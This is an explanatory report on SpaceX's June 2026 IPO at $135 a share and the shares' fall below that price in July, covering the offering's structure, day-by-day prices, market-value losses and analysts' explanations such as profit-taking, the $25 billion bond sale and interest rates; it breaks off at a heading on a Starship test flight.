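# The fall of SpaceX shares below their $135 offer price in July 2026, and what followed

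## What did investors buy at $135 a share?

SpaceX, the rocket, satellite-internet and artificial-intelligence company that Elon Musk founded and runs, first sold shares to the public in June 2026, at $135 each. They began trading on the Nasdaq on June 12. The price first dipped below $135 on July 15, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026). The shares first closed below $135 the next day and stood at about $108 by the end of the month.

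SpaceX's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, was the largest on record. The company raised $75 billion in the main sale. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, set the previous record in 2019, when it raised $29.4 billion (Quartz, 2026).

### The company

SpaceX began in 2002 as a rocket builder, but by 2025 most of its revenue came from internet access and most of its investment went into AI. The figures are in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus that SpaceX filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on June 3. A prospectus is the document in which a company describes its business, accounts and the risks to buyers before selling them shares.

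The Space business launches satellites, cargo and astronauts, mostly on the partly reusable Falcon 9 rocket. It is also developing Starship, a far larger rocket that SpaceX intends to make fully reusable. Connectivity is mainly Starlink, which had about 9,600 satellites in orbit and 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026. SpaceX gained its AI business by acquiring xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026. That business includes the Grok AI models, the social network X, and the Colossus data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee.

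| 2025 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Connectivity | $11.4 billion | +$4.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| AI | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Whole company | $18.7 billion | −$2.6 billion | $20.7 billion |

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. Capital spending is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and rockets. SpaceX's net loss for 2025 was $4.9 billion after interest, tax and other items.

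Starlink was the only one of the three businesses to make an operating profit. Its revenue grew by half in 2025 and its subscribers doubled, from 4.4 million to 8.9 million. But average monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $91 in 2024 to $81 in 2025, and to $66 in the first quarter of 2026. The Space business made an operating loss because SpaceX charged it $3.0 billion for Starship research and development. Without that expense, it would have made an operating profit of about $2.3 billion.

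The AI business lost roughly two dollars for each dollar of revenue. SpaceX did not own xAI in 2025, but because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX restated its past accounts as if they had already been combined. On that basis, the combined company made a net profit of $791 million in 2024. Its results were worsening at the time of the sale. The net loss for the first three months of 2026 was $4.3 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2025, and AI accounted for $7.7 billion of the quarter's $10.1 billion in capital spending.

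In May 2026, shortly before the sale, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent computing capacity in the Colossus data centres until May 2029, which changed the outlook for AI revenue. The rent is $1.25 billion a month, with lower payments in the first two months. The full rate comes to $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI business's 2025 revenue. However, either side may cancel on 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the contract is less secure than its end date suggests.

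SpaceX planned to spend the IPO proceeds on AI computing, launch sites and rockets, and more satellites, with the rest for general purposes. So a buyer at $135 was paying for a profitable internet provider and, to a large extent, for things SpaceX had yet to build.

### What came with a share

Investors bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Musk and other insiders hold Class B shares, which carry ten. Based on the share counts in the prospectus, the shares sold in the IPO make up 4.9% of the company's shares but carry just under 1% of the votes. Musk kept about 82% of the votes, enough to choose the board by himself.

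Buyers could not expect dividends either, because SpaceX told them it did not foresee paying any. Their return would have to come from a higher share price. The company's bylaws also restrict shareholder lawsuits. They require arbitration for certain claims, and only holders of at least 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price, may bring a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, typically against its directors.

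### How SpaceX set the price

In most American IPOs, the company and its underwriters, the banks that sell the shares for a fee, publish a price range first and set the final price last. In between, the company's executives go on a roadshow, a week or two of presentations to large investors, while the underwriters collect orders. If orders are plentiful, the shares are priced at the top of the range or above it. If orders are thin, the price is set lower or the sale is postponed. Outsiders can therefore get some idea of demand by comparing the final price with the range.

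SpaceX initially planned to give a price range, then switched to a single price. On June 1, the cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still had the usual wording, an expected price "between" two blanks, and referred to the midpoint of the range. Two days later, the company filed a second amendment with a single figure, $135. It announced that price when it opened the roadshow on June 4, and SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirmed it unchanged on June 11. Trading began the next morning.

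SpaceX explained only briefly how it arrived at $135. It said it negotiated the price with the lead banks, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and that they considered market conditions, the company's results and prospects, and the market value of similar companies. The banks could privately ask large investors about demand, but the public had no range against which to judge the final price, and $135 was not openly tested until the first day of trading.

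SpaceX also wanted an unusually broad range of first shareholders. It planned to sell about 30% of the shares, or $22.5 billion of the $75 billion main sale, to retail investors (individuals buying for themselves). Americans could apply through Charles Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood, SoFi and E*TRADE, at the same price and time as the big institutions. According to Davis Polk's *SpaceX $75 billion IPO* (2026), it was the first American IPO with simultaneous public offers in Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. SpaceX set aside up to 55,555,555 shares, a tenth of the main sale, for retail investors in Europe alone, according to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). The banks reserved up to another 5% for employees and people SpaceX's executives picked, possibly including the executives' friends and family.

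### Offer price, opening price and closing price

News reports measured the shares' rise and fall from several starting points, and the differences are large enough to confuse.

The offer price is what investors pay for shares in the IPO itself. SpaceX's offer price was $135 a share, and the company received that money less the banks' fee. Only investors whose orders the banks or brokers filled could buy at this price.

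The opening price, which is the price of the first trade on the exchange, was $150 on June 12. Investors who had received no shares in the offering had to pay about that much to buy them that morning. The money went to the sellers, not to SpaceX. The company's earlier shareholders could not sell yet, so the sellers were mostly investors who had just bought at $135.

SpaceX shares closed at $160.95 on June 12, their first day of trading. Michigan Public's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026) put the first-day gain at 19%, measured from the $135 offer price. MarketBeat's *SpaceX (SPCX) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026) put it at 7.3%, measured from the opening price. Both figures are correct, but only investors who bought in the IPO made 19%.

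One hundred shares cost $13,500 at the offer price, $15,000 at the opening price and $16,095 at the first close. At the end of July, when the price was $108, they were worth $10,800, a loss of 20% for buyers in the offering, 28% for those who bought at the open and 33% for those who bought at the close. Buyers in the offering, the most favoured group of public buyers, began to lose money when the price fell below $135 in mid-July. People who had bought on the exchange at $150 were already down 10% by then.

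The fall below $135 has two dates because a share can trade below a price during the day and recover before the close. SpaceX shares first traded below $135 on July 15 and first closed below it on July 16.

### The shares that could trade and the shares that could not

The float is the number of shares that the public can trade. In June, SpaceX's float was at most the 638.9 million shares it had sold in the offering, out of a total of 13.2 billion. Musk, employees and earlier investors held the other 95% under a lock-up, which restricted when they could sell.

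A lock-up is an agreement that bars existing holders from selling for a set time after an IPO, to keep large numbers of insiders' shares off the market while trading settles. Musk agreed to wait 366 days. Most other holders agreed to 180 days, with a series of early releases from August onwards, and some large shareholders accepted a longer term for part of their holdings. People who bought from the reserved 5% could sell at once.

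The same agreements restrict short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. A short seller who borrows a share, sells it at $150 and buys it back at $135 makes $15, less the cost of borrowing. If the price rises to $200 instead, the loss is $50, and the potential loss has no upper limit. Holders under the SpaceX lock-up may not sell short or, subject to some exceptions, lend their shares, so short sellers in the first weeks had to borrow mainly from the float.

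Underwriters are short sellers too, in a limited and open way, and this is where the greenshoe comes in. A greenshoe is an option that lets the underwriters buy extra shares from the company at the offer price. SpaceX gave its banks 30 days to buy up to 83,333,333, or 15% on top of the main sale. Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026) describes the device as standard in most American listings. It works as follows:

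1. The banks sell investors 15% more shares than they have bought from the company, which leaves them short of that number.
2. If the market price drops below the offer price, they buy the missing shares on the exchange. They make a small profit, and their buying helps to hold the price up.
3. If the market price rises, buying on the exchange would mean a loss, so they use the option and the company issues new shares at the offer price.

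SpaceX's shares opened at $150, $15 above the offer price. Buying 83.3 million shares at that price would have cost the banks $1.25 billion more than taking them from SpaceX at $135, and they exercised the whole option by June 15. The new shares covered their greenshoe position, and the 30-day window closed around July 11 anyway. When the price fell to $135 on July 15, the banks could no longer support it with greenshoe purchases.

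### The proceeds and the valuation

SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 in the main sale, for $75.0 billion. It sold another 83,333,333 through the greenshoe for $11.25 billion, bringing the total to 638,888,888 shares and $86.25 billion.

Most reports give a total of $85.7 billion, a figure that traces back to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The company called this "gross" proceeds, meaning the amount before fees, but the label looks like a mistake. SpaceX's prospectus had given $85.7 billion as the net amount it would receive if the banks used the full greenshoe, and SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported about $85.7 billion in net proceeds when covering the company's second-quarter results. The difference of some $550 million between gross and net proceeds is consistent with about $55 million in expenses and about $500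 million in fees to the underwriters, who took no fee on the greenshoe shares. Those fees were around 0.7% of the main sale, compared with the 4% to 7% typical of American IPOs.

Market capitalisation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Fortune (2026) put SpaceX's at roughly $1.77 trillion at the offer price. Dividing that by $135 gives 13.1 billion shares, which matches the prospectus count of 13.08 billion after the main sale (7.38 billion Class A and 5.70 billion Class B). The greenshoe raised the total to 13.16 billion.

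That count includes 1.3 billion Class B shares that Musk can vote but has not yet earned. He gets full ownership of one billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values, up to $7.5 trillion, and founds a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The rest depend on market value and on vast data centres away from Earth. Without these shares, the company was worth $1.59 trillion at $135 a share. The count leaves out shares that SpaceX might issue later. It had agreed to pay the telecoms company EchoStar 262 million shares, plus cash, for radio spectrum. It also held an option to buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, for $60 billion in stock, or about 444 million shares at the offer price. The two deals would create more new shares than the IPO did.

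SpaceX's 2025 revenue was $1.42 a share, based on 13.16 billion shares, and the IPO added about $6.50 a share in cash. The rest of the $135 depended on what buyers expected the company to earn in later years, which analysts disputed from the start.

Each $10 move in the share price changes SpaceX's market capitalisation by about $132 billion. At the first-day close of $160.95, the company was worth $2.12 trillion, and the drop from $135 to $108 cut its value by about $355 billion. Investors had never paid in most of that money. The float accounts for only $6.4 billion of each $132 billion, and the rest is a change in the value of shares whose owners were almost all under lock-up in June and July.

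## When did the shares first fall below $135, and how far did they fall?

The shares first fell below $135 on July 15, 2026, their 22nd day of trading. They first closed below that price the next day and did not close above it again that month. On July 31 they closed at $108.37, 19.7% below the offer price.

The decline had begun a month earlier, after the shares reached their highest close of $201.80 on June 16. About 70% of the drop from that close to the July 31 close came before the shares first closed below $135.

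The table gives the main closing prices, taken from Fusion Media's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)* (2026) for June and Fund Library's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026) for July. Both price lists cover the six trading days from June 25 to July 2, and their closing prices match on every day.

| Date | Close | Change on the day | Compared with $135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | $160.95 | +19.2% (from the offer price) | +19.2% |
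| June 16 | $201.80 | +4.8% | +49.5% |
| June 22 | $154.60 | −16.4% | +14.5% |
| June 30 | $170.86 | +4.1% | +26.6% |
| July 7 | $149.47 | −6.8% | +10.7% |
| July 15 | $135.27 | −0.6% | +0.2% |
| July 16 | $131.11 | −3.1% | −2.9% |
| July 17 | $123.99 | −5.4% | −8.2% |
| July 22 | $115.26 | −6.7% | −14.6% |
| July 31 | $108.37 | −3.4% | −19.7% |

### The first week

An exchange opens a newly listed share with an auction, in which it collects buy and sell orders and looks for the price that matches as many as possible. For SpaceX this took most of the morning of June 12. The first trade came just after 11:46 a.m. at about $150, according to Fortune (2026). The price then ranged from $149.34 to $176.52 that day, so some first-day buyers paid 18% more than others. Investors traded about 522 million shares that day, equal to four-fifths of the float.

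The shares rose even faster on their second day, Monday, June 15, gaining 19.6% to close at $192.50. On Tuesday, June 16, they opened above $200, climbed to $225.64 and fell back to close at $201.80. They did not reach $225.64 again in June or July. Reports of how far the shares fell from their high differ depending on which of Tuesday's prices they use. By July 31 the shares were down 52% from the intraday peak and 46% from Tuesday's close, which was their highest. Fortune (2026) used the 46% figure.

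At the peak, SpaceX's market capitalisation was briefly close to $3 trillion, based on 13.16 billion shares. At that day's close it was $2.66 trillion. Reports differ on whether SpaceX overtook Microsoft. According to Reuters' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price for the first time* (2026), it was briefly worth more than both Amazon and Microsoft. According to Financial News (2026), citing MarketWatch, it passed Amazon but only approached Microsoft. One outlet may have used the intraday peak and the other closing prices.

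The shares then fell 5.0% on Wednesday and 3.6% on Thursday. The market was closed on Friday, June 19, for a public holiday, so the first week of trading ended on Thursday at $185, 37% above the offer price. Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Shares End First Week of Trading Up 37% From IPO Price* (2026) put the company's value at $2.4 trillion, the sixth-largest in the world.

### June 22 to July 9

The largest one-day fall came on Monday, June 22. The shares opened at $176.04, about $9 below Thursday's close, and ended the day at $154.60, down 16.4%. Traders Union's *SpaceX sheds $400 billion in market value after record IPO* cites the Financial Times as putting the loss at $400 billion, the second-largest one-day loss for any company. That figure matches a fall of $30.40 a share multiplied by 13.16 billion shares.

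The price dipped again the next morning, to $147.11, before recovering to close at $156.11. Combs (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market*, reported that the dip had erased the gains since the listing. That was true measured from the $150 opening price, but investors who had paid the $135 offer price were still 9% ahead at the day's low.

For the rest of that week the shares closed between $153 and $155. They then rose for two days and closed at $170.86 on June 30, their highest close between the June 22 fall and the end of July. On July 1 they fell 7.8%.

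The shares first closed below their $150 opening price on July 7, at $149.47, according to the daily price list. TechCentral.ie's *SpaceX shares dip below debut price* (2026) instead dated the first close below $150 to July 8, when the shares closed at $148.30. They had also traded below $150 for part of the day on June 12, 23 and 26. On July 9 they closed at $152.16, their last close above the opening price that month.

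### The fall through $135, day by day

From July 10 to July 20, the shares fell for seven trading days in a row and lost 21% of their value. They closed at $145.30 on Friday, July 10, at $139.14 on Monday, and at $136.08 on Tuesday, July 14, $1.08 above the offer price.

The shares first traded below $135 on Wednesday, July 15. The day's low was $132.28 according to Reuters and $132.15 according to Outlook Business, both about 2% below the offer price. Neither outlet explains the difference, which may come from data services that count different trades. The shares recovered to close at $135.27, 27 cents above the offer price. At that price, the company was worth $1.78 trillion.

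There was no recovery on Thursday, July 16. The shares fell 3.1% and closed at $131.11, their first close below $135.

On Friday, July 17, the day after SpaceX called off a Starship launch, the shares fell another 5.4% to $123.99, about $11 below the offer price. Redmond (2026), in *SpaceX postponed a crucial launch*, described this as more than $10 below the price at which the shares started trading on the Nasdaq. That difference fits the offer price, but the first Nasdaq trade was at $150, about $26 above Friday's price. Over the week from Monday to Friday the shares lost 14.7%, and they did not close above $124 again in July.

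### July 20 to 31

The closing prices for the following week were:

- Monday, July 20: $119.85 (−3.3%)
- Tuesday, July 21: $123.54 (+3.1%)
- Wednesday, July 22: $115.26 (−6.7%)
- Thursday, July 23: $118.24 (+2.6%)
- Friday, July 24: $115.07 (−2.7%)

The shares first traded below the $135 offer price a week before July 22, and they closed below it on each of the four trading days before that date. Some people remember July 22 as the day the shares first fell below it, perhaps because that day brought the steepest one-day fall in the second half of the month. Quartz (2026) made a similar mistake on July 28, when it wrote that the shares had first dropped below $135 "last week" (July 20 to 24).

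By July 20 SpaceX had fallen from fifth to eighth place among American companies by market value, according to the MarketWatch ranking in Financial News, and had lost more than $1 trillion in just over a month. That loss is consistent with the fall since the June 16 close, which was $81.95 a share, or about $1.08 trillion for the whole company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk, whom the IPO had made the world's first trillionaire, posted "(Former) Trillionaire" on X on July 24.

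The shares fell more slowly in the last week of July. They closed at $113.50 on Monday and rose to $116.41 on Tuesday, then fell for three days, to $112.55, $112.20 and, on Friday, July 31, $108.37, their lowest close up to then. They had fallen on 17 of the month's 22 trading days.

### How large was the loss of market value?

Axios reported in *SpaceX is testing market gravity* that SpaceX lost a record $772.8 billion in market capitalisation "between June and July". Axios did not explain how it measured the loss or define the record, which was presumably for the largest one-month loss by any company.

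SpaceX shares fell by $62.49 in July, from $170.86 at the last close of June to $108.37 at the last close of July. Fund Library lists 13.18 billion shares, slightly more than the 13.16 billion that existed after the IPO. Multiplying the fall in price by Fund Library's count gives a loss in market value of about $824 billion, some $50 billion more than Axios reported.

The figure probably leaves out the last day of July. From the June 30 close to the July 30 close, the shares fell by $58.66, a loss of between $772 billion and $773 billion, depending on which of the two share counts is used. The reported figure lies within that range. The final day added another $50 billion to the loss.

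The choice of dates has a much larger effect. Here are three measures of the loss up to the July 31 close, all based on 13.18 billion shares:

| Starting point | Fall per share | Loss of market value |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, $135 | $26.63 | $351 billion |
| June 30 close, $170.86 | $62.49 | $824 billion |
| June 16 close, $201.80 | $93.43 | $1.23 trillion |

All three include the 1.3 billion shares that Musk can vote but has not yet earned. Without those shares, the loss for July is about $740 billion. By comparison, Apple gained $744.9 billion in market value in July, according to a figure IG (2026) published near the end of the month.

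### What four buyers lost

Investors had bought their shares at many different prices, but a change in market capitalisation measures every share from the same starting price. The next table compares four people who each invested $10,000 and kept their shares until July 31. It ignores trading costs and taxes, and allows fractions of a share.

| Bought at | Shares | Value at July 15 close | Value at July 31 close | Loss by July 31 |
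|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, $135 | 74.07 | $10,020 | $8,027 | 19.7% |
| Opening price, $150 | 66.67 | $9,018 | $7,225 | 27.8% |
| First close, $160.95 | 62.13 | $8,404 | $6,733 | 32.7% |
| Peak, $225.64 | 44.32 | $5,995 | $4,803 | 52.0% |

On July 15, the day that made the headlines, the first buyer was up $20, while the person who bought at the peak had lost about $4,000.

The shares had not traded below $135 on the exchange before July 15, so when the price fell to that level, everyone who had bought there earlier and still held their shares was at best breaking even. Buyers in the IPO, who had paid $135, were the last public shareholders to lose money.

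From June 12 to July 2, investors traded about 2.5 billion shares on the exchange, nearly four times the float, and never for less than $147.11. That total counts some shares many times, because fast traders can buy and sell the same share repeatedly in a day. Even so, a large part of the float could have changed hands well above $135 before the price fell that far.

An investor who received ten shares in the IPO at $135 and bought ten more at the first close of $160.95 paid an average of $147.98 a share. The shares first closed below that average on July 10, several days before they fell below the offer price.

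An IPO buyer who sold at the June 16 close made 49% and avoided the July fall. Someone who bought at the July 17 close of $123.99 paid 8% less than the IPO price but had lost 12.6% two weeks later.

The shares would have to rise 25% from $108.37 for buyers at the offer price to break even, and 38% for those who bought at the open. For anyone who bought at the peak, the price would have to more than double.

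## What did analysts blame for the fall in July?

Analysts mostly blamed investors selling to lock in gains, worry about SpaceX's borrowing to fund its AI plans, and the prospect of higher interest rates. News reports also mentioned a failed attempt to launch Starship on July 16, but the shares had first closed below $135 before that attempt.

These explanations are opinions, most of which analysts gave to reporters within a day or two of the fall. There are records of share prices, bond terms and launch times, but none of why sellers sold. The order of events can rule out an explanation or show that it accounts for only part of the fall, but can't prove that it is correct.

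### Profit-taking and fading excitement

On July 15, the day the shares first traded below $135, Reuters published comments from two market analysts and a SpaceX shareholder.

Daniela Hathorn, senior market analyst at the trading platform Capital.com, blamed the fall on profit-taking, a reassessment of the company's value, and "the unwinding of extremely bullish positioning". A bullish position is a bet that a price will rise. Investors often make such bets with borrowed money. If the price falls, the lender may demand more cash as security, and investors who cannot supply it have to sell, which pushes the price down further.

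Profit-taking fits the early part of the fall best. An IPO buyer's gain shrank from 49% at the June 16 close to less than 1% on July 14, so buyers had good reason to sell before they lost the rest. Public shareholders had almost no profit left to take below $135, yet the shares lost another 20% by July 31. Doubts about the company's value and forced selling by investors who had borrowed to buy shares could have continued at any price, but the Reuters report has no figures on how many such investors there were.

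Justus Parmar, chief executive of Fortuna Investments, which owns SpaceX shares, thought many shareholders wanted to turn some of their holdings into cash, and he expected more such selling later in the year. Quartz described these sellers as early holders. But the lock-up barred nearly everyone who had owned shares before the IPO from selling in July, so the selling must have come mainly from people who had bought in the IPO or on the exchange. Some of them may have wanted to sell before insiders could do so in August.

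Parmar, who had a financial interest as a shareholder, did not think investors could learn much about the company from the fall. He argued that SpaceX had raised the money for its next stage of growth, and that the results should be judged over years, not "30 days of trading."

Steve Sosnick, chief market analyst at the brokerage Interactive Brokers, blamed a lack of recent news to remind people why they had bought the shares. He did not think a fall of a couple of dollars below the offer price was a tragedy, but he thought it mattered for investors' mood because so many people watched SpaceX. A week earlier, TechCentral.ie had reported that the shares were falling without any notable change at the company or in the market.

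There had been some news, though, and much of it was favourable. On July 7 SpaceX joined the Nasdaq 100, an index that many funds copy by buying its members. Most of the banks that had sold the IPO published their first forecasts for the shares the same day. Tully (2026), in *SpaceX stock falls back to earth*, counted 17 price targets, and even the lowest, $190, was 19% above the previous day's close of about $160. The shares still fell 6.8% that day. Sosnick may have meant news about the business itself, such as a successful launch. If so, his explanation could still be right, but it would depend on which kinds of news investors cared about.

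David Brown, a finance professor at the University of Arizona, said in ABC News' *Why has SpaceX stock continued to fall?* (2026) that reversals like this tend to happen after an IPO. He saw more uncertainty than usual at SpaceX because nobody knew whether it would make enough money to justify its plans. He thought joining the Nasdaq 100 had not helped the shares because investors already knew that index funds would have to buy them.

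Dominic Pappalardo, chief multi-asset strategist at the investment manager Morningstar Wealth, attributed both the rise and the fall to publicity. He said eager buyers had competed for the roughly 5% of shares on the market, and that their enthusiasm faded as SpaceX dropped out of the headlines. This matches the timing well, since the price peaked on the third day of trading and then mostly declined. But weaker demand is usually inferred from a falling price, so separate evidence, such as a drop in orders from retail investors, would make the explanation much stronger.

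### The $25 billion bond sale

Reuters also attributed the fall partly to concern about debt-funded AI spending. That concern went back to June, when SpaceX sold bonds for the first time, less than two weeks after its shares began trading.

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower pays interest at a fixed rate, called the coupon, and repays the full amount on a set date. SpaceX used its bonds mainly to replace a bridge loan, a temporary loan that covers a company until it arranges longer-term funding. The company had taken out the $20 billion bridge loan in March to refinance older debt, according to The DESK's *SpaceX seeks bridge loan relief with mega bond issuance*. The bridge loan was due in September 2027, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX bankers prepare for bond sale of at least US$20 billion* (2026).

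SpaceX opened the bond sale on Monday, June 22, when reports put it at $20 billion or more. The next day SpaceX (2026) announced the final terms, with a total of $25 billion:

| Repayment due | Amount | Coupon | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $7.0 billion | 5.350% | $375 million |
| 2033 | $6.0 billion | 5.650% | $339 million |
| 2036 | $6.0 billion | 5.875% | $353 million |
| 2046 | $2.5 billion | 6.600% | $165 million |
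| 2056 | $3.5 billion | 6.650% | $233 million |

The interest comes to about $1.46 billion a year, a third of the 2025 operating profit of SpaceX's Connectivity business, which includes Starlink. Part of it would replace the interest SpaceX had been paying on the bridge loan.

Sources differ on what the bond sale was meant to fund. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance* (2026) listed repayment of the bridge loan, fees and general corporate purposes. *SpaceX kicks off its debut investment-grade bond sale* (Dina, 2026) described the sale as funding for AI data centres. If SpaceX had drawn the whole bridge loan, repaying it would have left only about $5 billion of the $25 billion raised to spend on AI.

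But investors had reason to expect much more borrowing. S&P Global Ratings, which grades companies' debt, thought SpaceX would probably spend more cash than it took in through 2030 and that the gap would widen sharply in 2027, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). SpaceX had more than $100 billion in cash on June 19, but its capital spending on AI alone was $7.7 billion in the first quarter. Other technology companies were borrowing heavily too. JPMorgan analysts called data-centre debt the largest single reason for near-record bond sales in early 2026, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026).

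### Why bond buyers and shareholders disagreed

Demand for the bonds was large but not exceptional. Orders peaked at almost $90 billion, about 3.6 times the amount on sale, but fell to $73 billion, or 2.9 times, by the time SpaceX set the final terms. Treasury & Risk put the average for investment-grade bond sales in 2026 at about four times.

SpaceX also had to pay more to borrow than similar companies. Its 2036 bonds yielded 1.4 percentage points more than US government bonds. Other bonds rated in the BBB tier, the lowest tier of investment grade, yielded about 1.0 point more on average.

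Grant Nachman, founder of the investment firm Shorecliff Asset Management, gave the reason: "The equity market owns the upside, bondholders don't." An investor with $1,000 of the 2036 bonds receives $58.75 a year and gets the $1,000 back in 2036. The investor receives nothing extra if Starship and orbital data centres make SpaceX several times more valuable, but SpaceX may not repay the bonds if those projects fail badly enough. Bond buyers therefore care mostly about whether SpaceX will have enough cash to pay them, while shareholders may accept years of losses for a chance at a very large gain.

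Rating agencies noted that SpaceX could protect its credit rating by cutting investment, and it could also raise cash by selling more shares. Either step would make repayment safer for lenders but could worry shareholders who had bought for future growth. Cutting investment would reduce that growth, and issuing new shares would leave them with a smaller part of the company.

Borrowing also avoids diluting existing shareholders. To raise $25 billion by selling shares at the June 22 close of $154.60, SpaceX would have had to issue about 162 million shares. But borrowing adds interest costs and may suggest that a company needs cash. Wealth Professional's *SpaceX loses nearly a quarter of its value in three trading days* cites Reuters as saying that both can lower a share price.

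### Did the bond sale cause the June 22 fall?

SpaceX's shares fell 16.4% on the day the company opened the bond sale. Financial News' *SpaceX Plunges for Third Straight Day on Bond Issuance* (2026) called the announcement the trigger. The timing fits that explanation fairly well. Semafor dated the first announcement of the plan to Thursday, June 18, and the market was closed that Friday, so Monday was the first full trading day afterwards.

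But the shares had already fallen 5.0% on Wednesday, June 17, before the reported announcement of the bond sale. Losing the entire $25 billion from the sale would have cost SpaceX about $1.90 a share, and the shares fell by $30.40. The bonds could explain a fall that large only if they changed investors' expectations about much larger sums. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Declines for a Third Day After Announcing Bond Sale* (2026) did describe the sale as the start of a much larger round of borrowing for AI.

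Reporters named other causes for that day's fall. Financial News mentioned a worldwide outage at X. InvestmentNews' *SpaceX IPO rocket plunges $400B wiping $300B off Musk's fortune* (2026) mentioned rising interest-rate expectations and a downgrade of SpaceX's environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating.

Technology shares were also falling, but not in the same pattern as SpaceX's. On June 22 the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell 0.4%, and the Nasdaq composite, which covers most shares on that exchange, fell 1.3%, according to KRMG's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 6/22/2026* (2026). The Nasdaq 100, which did not yet include SpaceX, fell only 0.2%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 5.2%, one of the worst losses among the largest companies. Couto (2026), in *US Stocks Close Mixed Pressured by Megacaps*, attributed that loss to the departure of another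 leading AI researcher.

The wider sell-off was worse on June 23, after a slump in South Korean chipmakers. The Nasdaq composite fell 2.2% and the memory-chip maker Micron lost 13.2%, as KRMG's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 6/23/2026* (2026) reported. SpaceX shares rose 1.0% that day, even as AI shares dropped. Their biggest fall had come on June 22, when the market was fairly calm, so most of that loss probably had to do with SpaceX itself.

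### Debt worries in July

The bonds lost value as soon as they began trading. SpaceX had sold the 2056 bonds at a spread of 1.75 percentage points, and by June 26 one large dealer was quoting a spread up to 0.28 points wider, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). When investors demand a higher yield, the price of an existing bond falls. Within days, investors across the whole issue had paper losses of about $305 million, or 1.2%.

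Traders blamed the bonds' fall on investors who had bought them for a quick resale, but some also saw a link with the shares. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, listed the fall in SpaceX's market value as one reason the bonds had weakened. The falling shares may therefore have pushed down the bonds, as well as the other way round. At first the two did not move together, as the share price was stable that week while the bonds were falling.

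By mid-July both were weak. On July 14, the day before the shares first traded below $135, JPMorgan strategists wrote that bond investors were demanding higher yields from the largest data-centre builders because those companies were selling debt ever faster. Fortune (2026) quoted the note three days later and reported that SpaceX's bonds were trading at levels comparable to junk bonds, which are rated below investment grade. All three main agencies had rated SpaceX investment grade in June.

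The bond prices support the debt explanation better than comments on the share price alone, because they show concern about SpaceX's debt in a separate market. They do not show how much of the fall in the shares was due to that concern.

SpaceX's spending plans may have added to the concern. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX stock erases all its gains and slides below IPO price* mentioned investors' worries about this spending. It also noted that SpaceX had agreed in June to buy Cursor, though it would pay in stock and so not need to borrow. Investors in July had no up-to-date spending figures because SpaceX did not publish its second-quarter accounts until August.

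### Interest rates and distant profits

The other financial worry in the Reuters report was that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, might raise interest rates. Higher rates tend to hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future.

A dollar received in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime. Investors therefore discount a future sum by dividing it by (1 + *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the yearly return they require and *n* is the number of years they have to wait. If interest rates on safe government bonds rise, investors usually require a higher return from risky shares too. The table uses illustrative rates to show what a future profit of $100 is worth today if the required return rises from 8% to 9%.

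| When the $100 arrives | Value today at 8% | Value today at 9% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | $92.59 | $91.74 | −0.9% |
| In 10 years | $46.32 | $42.24 | −8.8% |
| In 20 years | $21.45 | $17.84 | −16.8% |

The profit is the same in every row, but the rate rise reduces its present value far more in the later rows. SpaceX was losing money in 2026, and much of its value depended on businesses that barely existed. Its shares should therefore have been more sensitive to interest rates than those of a company already making large profits.

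The events of July 1 partly fit this explanation. Remarks by the Fed's chair that day pushed the ten-year Treasury yield up towards 4.5%, about 0.12 percentage points above the previous day's low, and traders expected one full rate rise in 2026, according to CME Group (2026), which runs the main American futures exchanges. SpaceX shares fell 7.8%. But in the example, a 0.12-point rise in the required return lowers the value of even a profit 20 years away by only 2.2%, so interest rates alone probably did not cause a fall that large.

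The explanation doesn't fit what happened two weeks later well. Figures published on July 14 showed that US consumer prices had fallen in June, for the first time in six years according to Hedgeweek. The chance of a July rate rise implied by futures prices dropped from 41.7% to 16.6% in a day, according to Interactive Brokers' *June CPI a salve for July rate hike concerns* (2026), and chip shares rose strongly. But SpaceX shares fell 2.2% that day and dropped below $135 the next morning.

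The shares fell to the offer price just as an early rate rise was becoming less likely. Some investors still expected a rise in September, until the inflation figures of August 12 made that less likely too, according to International Business Times' *July Inflation Was In Line With Expectations* (2026). Interest rates may have kept some buyers away throughout July, but they do not explain why the price fell below $135 when it did.

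### The 13th Starship test flight

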